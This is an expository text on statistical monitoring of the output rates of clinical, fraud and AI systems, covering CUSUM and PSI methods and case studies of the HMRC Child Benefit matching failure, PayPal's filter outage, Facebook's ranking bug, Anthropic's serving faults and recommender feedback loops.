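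They would also do worse with rarer events or smaller changes. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, tracked low Apgar scores, a sign that a newborn is in poor condition, at a hospital in Bristol. The usual rate among first-time mothers was 0.6%, and they wanted to detect a 50% rise in the odds. With a limit of 1.0, their simulated chart gave a false alarm every 1,730 deliveries on average and took 710 deliveries to detect a real rise. With a limit of 1.5, the figures were 4,420 and 1,300. The hospital had just under 2,000 such deliveries in the year they monitored, so the higher limit would have lengthened detection time from about four months to eight. They chose the lower limit because they considered a missed rise worse than an unnecessary investigation.

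The times between alarms vary widely, so a chart with a long average time between alarms may still go off early quite often. Hubig and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the probability of a false alarm over a set number of cases. The operator simulates many sequences of that length in which nothing has changed, runs the CUSUM on each without an alarm limit, and records the highest value it reaches. For a false alarm probability of 5%, the limit is the value that only 5% of the simulated runs exceed.

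This method is unreliable when there are few cases. Hubig's team ran it for small hospitals with seven relevant cases a year. In one group of low-risk patients, the simulated limit was zero, so the chart signalled at every case. Even where the limits worked as intended, the charts for small hospitals failed to detect most real deteriorations within the year.

### A trial on chest X-rays

Few published studies have applied these methods to the outputs of commercial medical AI. One is *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* by Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), who ran two chest X-ray products at two NHS trusts in Britain. Their monitoring software needed no labels, kept patient data inside each hospital and shared only summary results.

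A plain CUSUM would go off if older patients arrived, since many findings are more common in old age. Luis and colleagues therefore gave each patient an individual expected rate. For every finding that a product could report, they used an early set of X-rays to fit a statistical model that predicts the chance of a positive output from the patient's age and sex. If that chance is p, and the chart is tuned to an odds ratio R, the weights of this "risk-adjusted" CUSUM are

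- log(R/(1 − p + Rp)) for a positive output
- log(1/(1 − p + Rp)) for a negative one

The odds are the chance of a positive output divided by the chance of a negative one. Doubling the odds turns a 50% chance into 67% and can never raise a chance above 100%. With R = 2, a positive output adds 0.67 for a patient whose expected chance was 2%, but 0.43 for a patient whose expected chance was 30%.

The team ran one chart to detect a doubling of the odds and another to detect a halving. For each finding, they simulated 5,000 sequences without a change and set the limits so that about 5% of them would give a false alarm. Most findings stayed within the limits. For the first product, positive outputs rose for one kind of lung opacity and fell for two findings about the aorta, the body's main artery. For the second product, positive outputs rose for masses in the middle of the chest.

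It's unclear whether any of these four signals reflected a real problem. Neither product had a software update during the study, and the researchers did not measure accuracy. Age and sex capture only part of what differs between patients, so a change in who was getting X-rays could explain the signals. Chance could also explain them. If each product reported 20 findings, for example, there would be 80 charts, and a 5% false alarm probability would produce four signals on average even if nothing were wrong. Luis and colleagues did not correct for the number of charts and acknowledge that some signals may be due to chance.

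The study was also retrospective. The researchers ran stored X-rays through the software (898 at the first trust and 564 at the second), so they did not test how staff would respond to a live alarm. They could analyze only the first trust's outputs, because the platform deleted raw monitoring data after 30 days and they extracted the second trust's data too late. The first and last authors work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform. The study shows that risk-adjusted charts can run inside a hospital but gives little evidence that their alarms are useful.

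Luis and colleagues also charted how often human readers accepted the AI's results. At the second trust, acceptance rose from roughly 70% to just over 80% over ten sessions, a statistically significant trend for the readers as a group. But no individual reader's CUSUM crossed its limits, which suggests that 180 cases per reader are too few to detect a change of this size. Growing agreement might mean that readers had learned when to trust the software, or that they had stopped checking it. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes a similar chart for AI systems that grade other AI systems, tracking how often clinicians disagree with the grader in random audits.

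### The scores behind the rate

When a system scores its cases, the output rate is the share of scores above the alert threshold, so it doesn't change when scores move without crossing that threshold. In this invented example, the alert rate is the same in both weeks.

| Score | Usual week | Later week |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 50% | 30% |
| Low | 30% | 40% |
| Just below the threshold | 13.5% | 23.5% |
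| Alert | 6.5% | 6.5% |

A chart of the alert rate would show no change in the later week, even though scores have risen across much of the population and many more patients are now close to setting off an alert. A slight further rise in scores could double the alert rate.

The travel site Booking.com uses the shape of the score distribution to check models before labels arrive. A model that predicts whether a guest will write a review, for example, can't be checked against outcomes until after the trip. *150 successful machine learning models* (Bernardi et al., 2019) calls this method response distribution analysis. For a model that sorts cases into two classes, the desired pattern is a smooth distribution with two peaks and "one clear stable point". One peak holds the cases with high scores and the other holds those with low scores, with few cases between them. If the threshold lies in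 that gap, a small shift in scores changes few outputs. If the two peaks merge into one, the model may no longer be separating the classes, even if the share of scores above the threshold hasn't changed.

The company reports that the method catches defects very early, but it is a rule of thumb. A model can separate cases confidently but incorrectly, and for a rare condition such as sepsis, the upper peak of the score distribution may be too small to see.

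The population stability index, or PSI, reduces a change in distribution to one number. Banks use it widely to monitor credit scores, since they have to wait a year or so to learn who has defaulted. The operator divides the scores into bands. If qⱼ is the share of cases in band j in a reference period and Pⱼ is the share now, then

PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) × log(Pⱼ/qⱼ)

The index is zero if nothing has changed, and every band that grows or shrinks adds to it. In the invented example it is 0.19.

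On a customary scale that du Pisanie and colleagues trace to Lewis, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper cutoff at 0.2. Du Pisanie and colleagues find such cutoffs hard to justify statistically, because the PSI that chance alone can produce depends on the number of cases and the number of bands.

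The size of this effect follows from a result they cite. When nothing has changed, a rescaled PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution. With ten bands and 100 cases, chance alone would push the index above 0.1 about a third of the time. With 10,000 cases, the index would rarely exceed 0.002. The same cutoff is therefore much too sensitive for a small clinic and very lax for a large hospital system.

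The customary PSI cutoffs are especially lax for rare outputs. If the alert rate doubles from 6.5% to 13% and the other bands shrink in proportion, the PSI is only 0.05, which counts as no substantial change. With just two bands, alert and no alert, the sepsis surge gives a PSI of 0.11 in week 3 and 0.15 in week 5, when 23% of patients were setting off alerts. Both values count as a small change. Finer bands can only raise the index, so the full scores might have given a stronger signal, but an operator who relied on the cutoffs could have missed the surge.

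The formula also fails if a band is empty in one of the two periods, because the index is then infinite. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest a simpler measure, the overlap, which takes the smaller of the two periods' shares in each band and adds these up. The overlap in the example is 80%, so at least one patient in five has moved to a different band.

No measure of the distribution can separate a change in the people from a change in how a system measures them. Du Pisanie's team describes a credit model that treats recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender enters the market and runs a check on everyone, every customer has one more enquiry and looks riskier, although nobody's finances have changed. The team also simulates two customer characteristics that shift in opposite directions, leaving the average predicted risk roughly unchanged. An analyst who watches only the average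 would conclude that the population is stable. Running the index on each characteristic as well as on the score avoids that mistake.

### Weekly cycles, seasons and subgroups

Many output rates follow a weekly cycle. Hospitals do less planned surgery at weekends, for example, so the remaining patients may be sicker on average. Suppose a hospital with about 1,430 patients a day flags 6% of them on weekdays and 7.75% at weekends. If the operator charts every day against a single baseline of 6.5% and sets the limits from the observed day-to-day variation, the upper limit is about 9.6%. A Tuesday at 9% then raises no alarm, although that is 1.5 times the normal weekday rate. On a chart of weekdays only, the upper limit would be 7.9%, and the same Tuesday would be well above it. Charting weekly totals also removes the cycle, but a fault that begins on a Monday may go unnoticed until the following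 Monday.

Seasonal changes are harder to account for, because an operator may have only two or three past winters to learn from. Anhøj and colleagues advise against using ordinary control charts on strongly seasonal data without adjusting the data first. The Mayo Clinic bases its limits for counts on data from before the current calendar year, to allow for changes over time in the number of scans.

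A simulation in *Risk-adjusted zero-inflated Poisson CUSUM charts for monitoring influenza surveillance data* shows that a fixed baseline can make false alarms more or less frequent than intended. The charts were designed to give one false alarm per 400 observations. Those that treated the expected level as constant gave one every 270 to 300 observations in two of the three settings, and one every 430 to 440 in the third. Those that adjusted the expected level stayed close to 400 in all three.

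Separate charts for hospitals, wards or patient groups can show a shift that a pooled chart does not, such as the fall in the alert rate at some small hospitals during the COVID-19 surge. If the alert rate doubles from 6.5% to 13% on a ward with 500 of a hospital's 10,000 weekly patients, the hospital's overall rate rises only to 6.8%, which is within the pooled chart's limits. The upper limit on the ward's own chart is 9.8%, which the doubled rate clearly exceeds.

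Each added chart produces its own false alarms. If 20 wards each have one false alarm in 370 weeks, the hospital will have one about every 18 weeks. Smaller groups also take longer to yield enough evidence, which is why Sibanda and Sibanda split the mothers in their study into only two groups. Watching for falls as well as rises also makes false alarms more frequent. With the lower limit, Sibanda and Sibanda's chart for rises among first-time mothers gave a false alarm every 1,730 deliveries, but adding the chart for falls shortened the interval to 650 deliveries.

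An operator also cannot safely copy the limits from one group to another. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) used CUSUMs to monitor gaps in error rates between groups of simulated patients. False alarms and missed shifts depended much more on the randomly generated set of patients than on the disease the model predicted. A limit that worked well for one set did not work well for the next.

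An operator with many charts can compensate by widening the limits on each. With 20 independent charts, setting the limits about 3.8 standard deviations from the baseline, instead of three, keeps the combined rate of false alarms to one in 370 weeks. For the ward with 500 patients, that raises the upper limit from 9.8% to 10.7%, still below a doubled rate of 13%.

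## Faults in data and software: fraud flags, ranking errors and model serving

A control chart shows that a rate has moved, and the shape of the movement may be a clue to the cause. The sepsis surge of 2020 took about four weeks to build. A software release can affect every case that passes through the changed code on the same day, so a fault tends to produce a sudden step in the rate. One of the best-documented exceptions is a British benefit fraud check, in which the rate that should have revealed a fault hardly moved.

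### How a fault moves the rate

Suppose a hospital uses a model that flags 650 of its 10,000 weekly patients, including 160 of the 200 who are sick. Then a laboratory link breaks, and one blood value stops arriving for a fifth of patients. The software fills the gap with a zero, which the model treats as dangerously low, so it flags 40% of the affected patients, at the same rate for sick and healthy.

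| | Patients | Correct flags | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value arrives | 8,000 | 128 | 392 |
| Zero filled in | 2,000 | 16 | 784 |
| Total | 10,000 | 144 | 1,176 |

The output rate doubles to 13.2%, but the hospital catches 16 fewer sick patients. The positive predictive value falls from 25% to 11%.

The default value determines whether the output rate rises or falls. If the software fills in a typical healthy value instead, the affected patients look well. This fault is harder to notice than the other and more dangerous. If the model then flagged only 1% of the affected patients, the output rate would fall from 6.5% to 5.4%, which is easy to overlook, and the hospital would miss about 32 more sick patients than usual.

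A changed unit can have a more drastic effect. If a fraud model built for amounts in euros receives them in cents, a €40 purchase looks like one of €4,000. Suppose a retail chain that accounts for 3% of a bank's card payments starts sending amounts in cents, and the model flags all of the chain's payments. If the bank normally flags 1% of payments, it will now flag about 4%.

Many systems also have a filter that discards obvious errors before anyone acts on a flag. If the filter normally discards a share f of the flags, removing it multiplies the number that get through by 1/(1 − f). For example, losing a filter that discards 12% of flags lets about 14% more through. If the filter was accurate, most of the extra flags are false.

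Moving the alert threshold changes the alert rate without changing the scores. In the invented score distribution used earlier, 13.5% of patients were just below the threshold, so lowering it by one band would raise the alert rate from 6.5% to 20%. An operator who also charts the scores can recognize this fault quickly because the score chart stays flat.

A stale table changes the flag rate more slowly. A payment model may look up each shop in a list of known merchants and treat unlisted shops as risky. If the nightly update stops running, the number of unlisted new shops grows and the flag rate gradually rises, then drops back when someone reloads the table. Because the rise is gradual, a CUSUM suits this fault better than an ordinary control chart.

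### The usual signature

Apart from stale tables, these faults usually cause a step in the rate that coincides with a release and affects mainly one segment of cases. The segment tends to be a technical one, such as the cases from one laboratory's data feed, one version of an app or one group of servers. Changes in illness or crime can also be limited to some groups, but there is no reason for them to affect users of version 4.2 of an app and not users of version 4.1. If the rate doubles for one version and stays level for the other among otherwise similar users, a fault is much more likely than a change in the world.

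The timing of a shift is limited evidence of its cause. At a company that releases software every day, every shift coincides with a release. Many companies also release a change to a few users first and then to more, so the rate changes gradually instead of suddenly. A fault may also have no effect until something else triggers it. An operator can see the signature only with a fault-free period for comparison, which the British tax authority lacked in its weekly figures.

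### Travel records and Child Benefit

In August 2025, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, began a large-scale search for parents who had moved abroad and were still claiming Child Benefit, which goes to around 6.9 million families. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes what went wrong. The Home Office compared a list of claimants with airline passenger records and returned the names of those who seemed to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or more. The system was automated data matching, not a learned model, and HMRC told the auditors that its staff made the decisions to suspend payments, but the output-rate identity still applies.

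HMRC knew that the travel records were imperfect. They showed who intended to fly, so a parent who cancelled a trip could appear to have left. They also covered only flights, so someone who flew out and came home by ferry could appear never to have returned.

In a 2024 pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants and got back 4,262 matches. It removed 79 through basic checks, such as whether the claimant had died. Experienced staff then searched payroll tax records for signs that the others were still working in Britain. This employment check removed another 527, or 12% of the original matches. HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 claimants, suspended their payments and found that 61% of these claimants were ineligible.

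Before the full rollout, HMRC dropped the employment check from the start of the process because the experienced staff were not yet available and it considered the check too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them. It also replaced the six-page letter for people who had traveled to European Economic Area countries with a 14-page one containing more than 70 questions. The Home Office data also changed, by accident, to cover absences over the previous five years instead of the previous 12 months, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun.

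By the end of October, HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries. To compare the pilot and the rollout fairly, the National Audit Office counted all the matches that HMRC investigated, including those that the employment check removed. HMRC ran this check before opening enquiries in the pilot, but in the rollout it brought back a simpler version in late October and applied it to people whose payments it had already suspended.

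| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Removed by employment check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Not yet decided in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |

At least 14,156 families who were eligible, or whom the employment check cleared, had therefore temporarily lost their payments. If the rollout had been as accurate as the pilot's enquiries, the number would have been about 9,200.

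### Why the number of flags gave no warning

HMRC had planned for a large increase. It expected to find 20,475 ineligible claims in the 2025–26 financial year, which would have required about 33,600 enquiries at the pilot's success rate. It opened 23,794, well within that plan. The weekly count mostly reflected how fast staff worked through the 40,537 matches HMRC had received. HMRC set that pace itself, opening 200 to 400 enquiries a week in August and more than 5,000 a week by late October.

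The natural alternative is the match rate, the share of claimants whom the Home Office identified as possibly abroad. It doesn't depend on the size of the rollout or the number of staff. A window five times as long should catch more absences, so the rate ought to have risen. But HMRC told the auditors that the match rate was consistent with the pilot's, which was why it hadn't noticed the longer window at first.

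It is unclear why the rate held steady, though the claimants in the larger batch may have differed from the random sample in the pilot. A steady match rate can hide a large change in who is matched. For every 1,000 claimants in the pilot, HMRC investigated about 21 matches, of whom about 11 were ineligible and 10 eligible. If the rollout also produced 21 matches per 1,000, the final results imply that about 8 were ineligible and 12 eligible, so the fall in correct flags would have nearly offset the rise in false ones.

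### Signals that could have warned HMRC

The share of matches that became enquiries rose from 86% in the pilot to 95% in the rollout, because the initial checks removed fewer matches. HMRC could have calculated this in the first week, without waiting to learn who was eligible. It had dropped the employment check on purpose, so the figure would not have revealed anything hidden, but it would have shown how large an effect the decision had.

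A small sample would have been more informative. One experienced officer could have run the employment check on 200 open enquiries. The officer would have found about 25 people with jobs in Britain at the pilot's rate, or about 45 at the rate of the check HMRC eventually ran, though the two numbers are not strictly comparable because the later check was more lenient. Either result would have shown that HMRC was suspending payments to many people whose eligibility its own records supported.

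In the pilot, no absence could date from more than a year back, so a chart of the dates, or just the earliest date in the file, would have exposed the longer window as soon as the data arrived. Some records were also obviously impossible. HMRC opened enquiries into claims for children born after the parent's supposed absence.

The clearest warning was already in the pilot's results for Northern Ireland. People there often fly from Belfast and return through Dublin, crossing a land border where nobody records their arrival. The Detail's *HMRC rolled out anti-fraud system despite pilot showing almost 80% error rate* reports that only 28 of the 129 families the pilot flagged in Northern Ireland had left. Across the UK, 43% of the flagged families had not left.

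The pilot's Northern Ireland sample was large enough to reveal the problem, but only if someone broke the results down by region. Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told MPs that the sample was probably only about 140 cases and may have been too small, according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026). But at the national error rate, about 55 of the 129 flags would have been wrong, with a standard deviation of 5 to 6. The actual number was 101, about eight standard deviations higher.

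A chart of flags by region would not have exposed the fault with the Irish border, because the pilot used as the baseline already contained it. Northern Ireland supplied about 3% of the matches in the pilot and 3.5% of the enquiries in the rollout. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 people in Northern Ireland and found 744 of them eligible, an error rate of 90%.

HMRC in fact learned of the trouble from phone calls. The National Audit Office compared the weekly calls with the number of active enquiries.

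| Week beginning (2025) | New enquiries | Active enquiries | Calls | Calls per 100 active enquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 11 | 312 | 871 | 85 | 10 |
| September 8 | 268 | 1,755 | 141 | 8 |
| September 15 | 1,438 | 3,038 | 132 | 4 |
| September 29 | 3,607 | 8,668 | 1,131 | 13 |
| October 13 | 4,599 | 16,850 | 2,156 | 13 |
| October 27 | 743 | 20,004 | 3,205 | 16 |
| November 3 | 0 | 15,015 | 2,803 | 19 |

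HMRC expected calls to increase along with enquiries, and did not realise it needed to act until around mid-October. The last column is a better signal than the number of calls because it allows for the size of the operation, but it is still hard to interpret. People call after they receive a letter, so the ratio falls in a week with many new enquiries and rises in the following weeks. Dividing each week's calls by the enquiries opened the week before gives between 20% and 33% for the last three full weeks of August, and between 41% and 61% for October. Claimants did call more in October, but this doesn't show that the flags had become less accurate. Unresolved cases were piling up, so people who had gone weeks without payments may have called again, and press reports from mid-October may have prompted others to call.

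The employment check was already missing and the five-year window already in place when the rollout started, so the weekly figures show no step change from the fault's introduction. An operator who used August as a baseline would have treated the fault's effects as normal.

### How early results misled in both directions

Confirmed outcomes should have shown how accurate the flags were, but they arrived in a misleading order. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), told MPs the share of closed cases in which the claimant turned out to be ineligible.

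| Cases closed by | Cases closed | Confirmed ineligible |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3,000 | 19% |
| November 2025 | 11,800 | 8% |
| December 2025 | 13,800 | 8% |
| January 2026 | 18,100 | 27% |
| February 2026 | 23,300 | 41% |
| July 2026 | 23,700 | 39% |

Eligible parents had lost money, so they had a strong reason to reply quickly. HMRC also automatically restored payments to those with jobs in Britain. People who had really moved away often didn't answer, and HMRC had to wait before closing their cases. So for two months the scheme looked far less accurate than it was.

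The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* quotes an internal HMRC report from mid-November 2025, which described the data exchange as working "as expected" and still predicted that around 64% of cases would prove ineligible. The final figure was well below that prediction but well above the 8% found ineligible among the cases closed by then.

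In January 2026, PublicTechnology reported that HMRC had resumed payments to 17,048 claimants by the end of December. By July, HMRC had confirmed only about 14,400 as eligible, which suggests that it resumed some payments to people it later judged ineligible. An operator who needs an early estimate could pick a random sample of cases at the start and resolve every one, so that the easy cases don't dominate the estimate.

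### Why confirmed ineligibility fell

HMRC attributes the fall from 54% to 38% mainly to its own fixes. In October 2025 it began letting people confirm their eligibility by phone without sending documents. It also told the auditors that the later employment check was less robust than the pilot's and worked in the claimant's favor. If this is right, the standard of proof may have changed while the matches stayed as good as before. The National Audit Office agrees that the phone calls probably made it easier for claimants to confirm eligibility.

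The explanation is plausible, since a lower standard of proof lets some ineligible people through, but it is incomplete because a high standard also produces errors. HMRC ended payments to people who did not respond, so an eligible parent who never answered the pilot's letter would have counted as ineligible. Some of the fall may therefore have occurred because the rollout's final decisions were more accurate than the pilot's.

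The missing employment check can't explain the fall from 54% to 38%, because both percentages include the people whom the check removed. It partly explains the larger fall in ineligible claims per enquiry, from 61% to 38%. If HMRC had removed the 5,327 people with British jobs before opening enquiries, it would have found an ineligible claimant in about 49% of the remaining enquiries. By this rough estimate, the missing check accounts for about half the fall. The easier standard of proof, the longer window and the mix of claimants account for the rest, but the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

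Results from the capped restart in 2026 are consistent with this estimate. Marks reports that, with the employment check back in place, almost half of the first 650 or so cases to close involved ineligible claimants. That share may rise as the slower cases close.

### A failed filter at PayPal

In the HMRC case, the missing filter and its consequences were inside one organization. When a filter protects someone else's system, people at another company may be the first to see the fault.

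In late August 2025, German banks noticed millions of suspicious direct debits from the payment company PayPal. A direct debit lets a company withdraw money from a customer's bank account with the customer's permission. PayPal normally screens debit requests because criminals can submit false ones. The Paypers' *German banks halt EUR 10 billion in PayPal transactions over fraud* (2025) cites a report in the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung that this screening had wholly or largely stopped working. Several banks, including Bayerische Landesbank, Hessische Landesbank and DZ Bank, responded by halting PayPal debits, according to TechRadar's *PayPal glitch triggers chaos as European banks freeze ‘billions’ in transactions*.

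Reports differ on the value of the blocked payments. Süddeutsche Zeitung put it at more than €10 billion, without naming its sources, while a banking source told Reuters it was between hundreds of millions and billions of euros. Both estimates include legitimate payments that the banks stopped, so neither measures the amount of fraud. The blocks also left merchants waiting for their money.

PayPal briefly described a temporary service interruption that had affected "certain transactions" and said it had resolved the issue, according to *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns*, a Reuters report carried by Business Recorder. The German Savings Banks Association more directly confirmed "incidents involving unauthorised direct debits initiated by PayPal", as quoted in Payments Industry Intelligence's *European banks scramble after PayPal payment glitch sends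 billions*. The account of the filter failure itself comes from the newspaper's reporting.

If that account is right, the same fault moved two output rates in opposite directions. The share of debits that PayPal's filter blocked must have dropped toward zero, while the share that looked suspicious to the banks jumped. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 of a million debits are fraudulent and the filter normally stops 95% of them. The banks then receive 500 fraudulent debits, about 0.05% of the total. If the filter fails, they receive all 10,000, or 1%, a twentyfold increase.

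For the banks, this was a real rise in prevalence. Their systems could have been working perfectly, and their own software logs would not have explained the surge. An operator whose flags suddenly rise should therefore check its own recent releases and ask its data suppliers whether one of their filters has failed.

A drop to zero at the source is easy to detect if someone watches for it. A filter that blocks 1% of a million debits a day stops about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 100 if the debits are independent. A day with no blocks is therefore about 100 standard deviations below normal. But a monitor that checks only for rises in fraud flags would miss the drop, and the day might even look unusually good on a dashboard of completed payments.

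### Facebook's ranking fault

A fault in Facebook's News Feed also involved a filter, but this one demoted posts instead of blocking them. Facebook's ranking system gives less prominence to some content that it does not delete, such as posts from accounts that repeatedly share misinformation. In October 2021, engineers noticed a surge in views of this content. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), based on an internal company report, says that the system had failed to demote the posts and that views of the repeat offenders' posts rose by as much as 30% worldwide. The system had also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media.

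The engineers could not find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks and then came back several times until they fixed the fault on March 11, 2022. According to the internal documents, the fault dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021. A search of that month's releases might therefore have found the trigger but not the fault itself. Because the surge faded without a repair, an engineer who had just tried a fix could easily have concluded that it worked.

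Meta, Facebook's parent company, confirmed the fault but disputed its importance. A spokesperson told The Verge that the company had detected inconsistencies on five occasions, which matched "small, temporary increases to internal metrics", and that the fault had no meaningful long-term effect on those metrics. The internal report called it a "massive ranking failure" that had exposed as much as half of all News Feed views to potential risks. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a 30% rise in views for a small group of accounts may hardly change the total for all accounts, and a view exposed to a potential risk isn't necessarily a view of harmful content. Monitoring demoted content as a separate segment makes such a fault visible.

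### Anthropic's serving faults

A chatbot has no single alert rate to watch, but its operator can count features of its answers. InfoQ (2025), drawing on Anthropic's account, describes three overlapping faults that degraded the answers of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, in August and September 2025. The faults were in the software and servers that run the models, which had not changed.

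- From August 5, some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs.
- From August 25, a wrong setting on one type of server corrupted the output of Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1.
- A hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, affected the Haiku 3.5 model for almost two weeks.

The routing fault shows how a small fault can barely change an overall figure. According to an unofficial summary of Anthropic's account, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a change in how Anthropic distributed work across its servers made the fault much more common, and two days later it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. Suppose that users complain about 5% of normal answers and 15% of misrouted ones. The overall complaint rate would then rise from 5% to only 5.08% when the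 fault affected 0.8% of requests, and to 6.6% when it affected 16%. The larger increase coincided with a change to the system, which fits the usual signature, but that change had amplified a fault that was already more than three weeks old.

The fault also affected users very unevenly. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server. The fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service, and on Google's the share stayed below 0.0004%. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too, so some users had problems repeatedly while others using the same model noticed nothing.

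The corrupted output was easier to recognize. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (snowan) reports that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and that code contained syntax errors. An operator can count both automatically, without knowing whether an answer is right. Answers to English questions rarely contain Thai characters, unless the question is about Thailand or its language. If the usual rate is one in 100,000 and a fault raises it to one in 1,000, a sample of 100,000 answers will contain about 100 such answers instead of one. But this check works only if someone thought of the symptom beforehand, and it would have missed misrouted requests that produced fluent but slightly worse answers.

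Anthropic gave several reasons for the slow detection. Its routine tests missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong (quoted in Willison, 2025). Detection was also harder because the faults overlapped and each produced different symptoms on different platforms, which left Anthropic with what it called "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause". Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that the company had found the causes and put fixes in place by September 12, more than five weeks after the routing fault began.

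Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces another wave of complaints to three changes made between March 4 and April 16, 2026. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation". At first, the company found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. When segments of traffic drop suddenly at different times, the total can show a decline with no clear steps.

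One of the changes had a side effect that an operator could have measured without judging any answers. To save computing costs, Anthropic deleted Claude's older reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, but a bug made the deletion repeat at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The system also kept losing its cache, the stored text that saves it from processing the same input again, which Anthropic believes is why some users reported reaching their usage limits sooner. Cache misses per request are easy to log, and a rise confined to sessions that had once been idle would have pointed almost directly to the faulty code.

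A change at Anthropic could have passed unnoticed on a chart for the same reason that HMRC's enquiries did. Anthropic had told Claude to keep its final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more detail, because its newest model was too wordy. A chart of answer length would have shown the drop the engineers intended. They had found no harm in weeks of internal testing, but when they later ran a broader set of tests, one showed a 3% decline, and they withdrew the instruction four days after its release.

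## Feedback loops in recommenders and language models

A feedback loop can shift an output rate for months even when every part of the system works as intended, because the system learns from data that its own outputs helped to create. The best-studied examples are recommenders, which choose the videos, songs or products that each user sees. For a recommender, the useful output rate is the share of recommendations that go to one item or category, such as gaming videos, because the system is choosing among items rather than deciding whether a case has a condition.

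### How a category's share grows

Clicks on recommended videos become training data for the next version of the model, which shows more videos of the kinds that got clicks and collects still more clicks on them. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023), which describes live experiments on a large short-video platform, attributes this loop to missing data. Users give feedback only on what the system shows them, so each round of training strengthens the profile the system already has.

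A simple rule describes the growth. Let s be the category's share of recommendations, and let r be its click advantage, meaning clicks per showing in the category divided by clicks per showing elsewhere. If the next model hands out recommendations in proportion to clicks, then

new s = r × s / (r × s + 1 − s)

Suppose gaming videos get 2% of recommendations and users click on them 1.5 times as often as on other videos. Gaming then collects about 3% of all clicks, so the next model gives it 3% of recommendations. The "no fixed slots" column below continues this calculation. In the other two columns, the operator always fills some slots with the original mix, which is 2% gaming.

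| Retraining round | No fixed slots | 20% of slots fixed | 40% of slots fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 3.7% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 9.4% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| 6 | 18.9% | 8.9% | 4.6% |
| 8 | 34.3% | 12.5% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 54.1% | 16.7% | 5.4% |
| 15 | 89.9% | 27.5% | 5.9% |
| 20 | 98.5% | 35.4% | 6.1% |

Without fixed slots, the share gains one percentage point in round 1 and ten points in round 10. An engineer who noticed the jump in round 10 might search that week's releases for a cause and find nothing, because the same process had been running since the start. Every round multiplies the odds of a gaming video by 1.5, which raises a share near half by many more percentage points than a small one.

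With fixed slots, the share levels off at about 42% in one case and 6% in the other. If a fraction e of the slots is fixed, a small share grows by a factor of roughly (1 − e) × r per round. When this factor is below 1, as it is with 40% of slots fixed, growth fades early.

The rule assumes that r is constant. If people tire of gaming videos as they see more of them, r falls and the share levels off sooner. If seeing more of them increases people's interest, r rises and the share grows faster.

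### What simulations show

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users choosing among items, with ten new items arriving each round, and compared six ways of recommending. They held users' tastes constant, so any growth in homogeneity had to come from the feedback loop. They ran each recommender under two schedules, training it either once, after 50 rounds, or after every round from the tenth onward.

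They measured how much similar users' choices overlapped, using the overlap under a recommender that knew everyone's true preferences as a baseline. When the recommenders were trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above the baseline and then returned to it. With repeated training, the overlap exceeded the baseline for every recommender except the random one, and the excess kept growing without making users better off. Users who benefited less from the recommendations generally had the most excess overlap.

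*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates a user whose tastes also change. The user sees 5 of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Clicking on an item moves the user's interest in it by a small fixed amount, and not clicking moves it by the same amount in the opposite direction. Four of the five recommenders quickly narrowed to the five items whose appeal grew fastest with exposure, while the fifth recommended items at random.

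Narrowing was faster with a recommender that had exact data on the user's current interests than with two that had to learn them from clicks. An operator therefore can't rule out a feedback loop by showing that the model predicts clicks well.

Jiang and colleagues also tested remedies. Adding a little randomness to the fully informed recommender sped up the narrowing because it helped the system find the most self-reinforcing items, but larger amounts slowed it down. The best remedy was to keep exploring at random while steadily adding new items, so that no item had to appear indefinitely.

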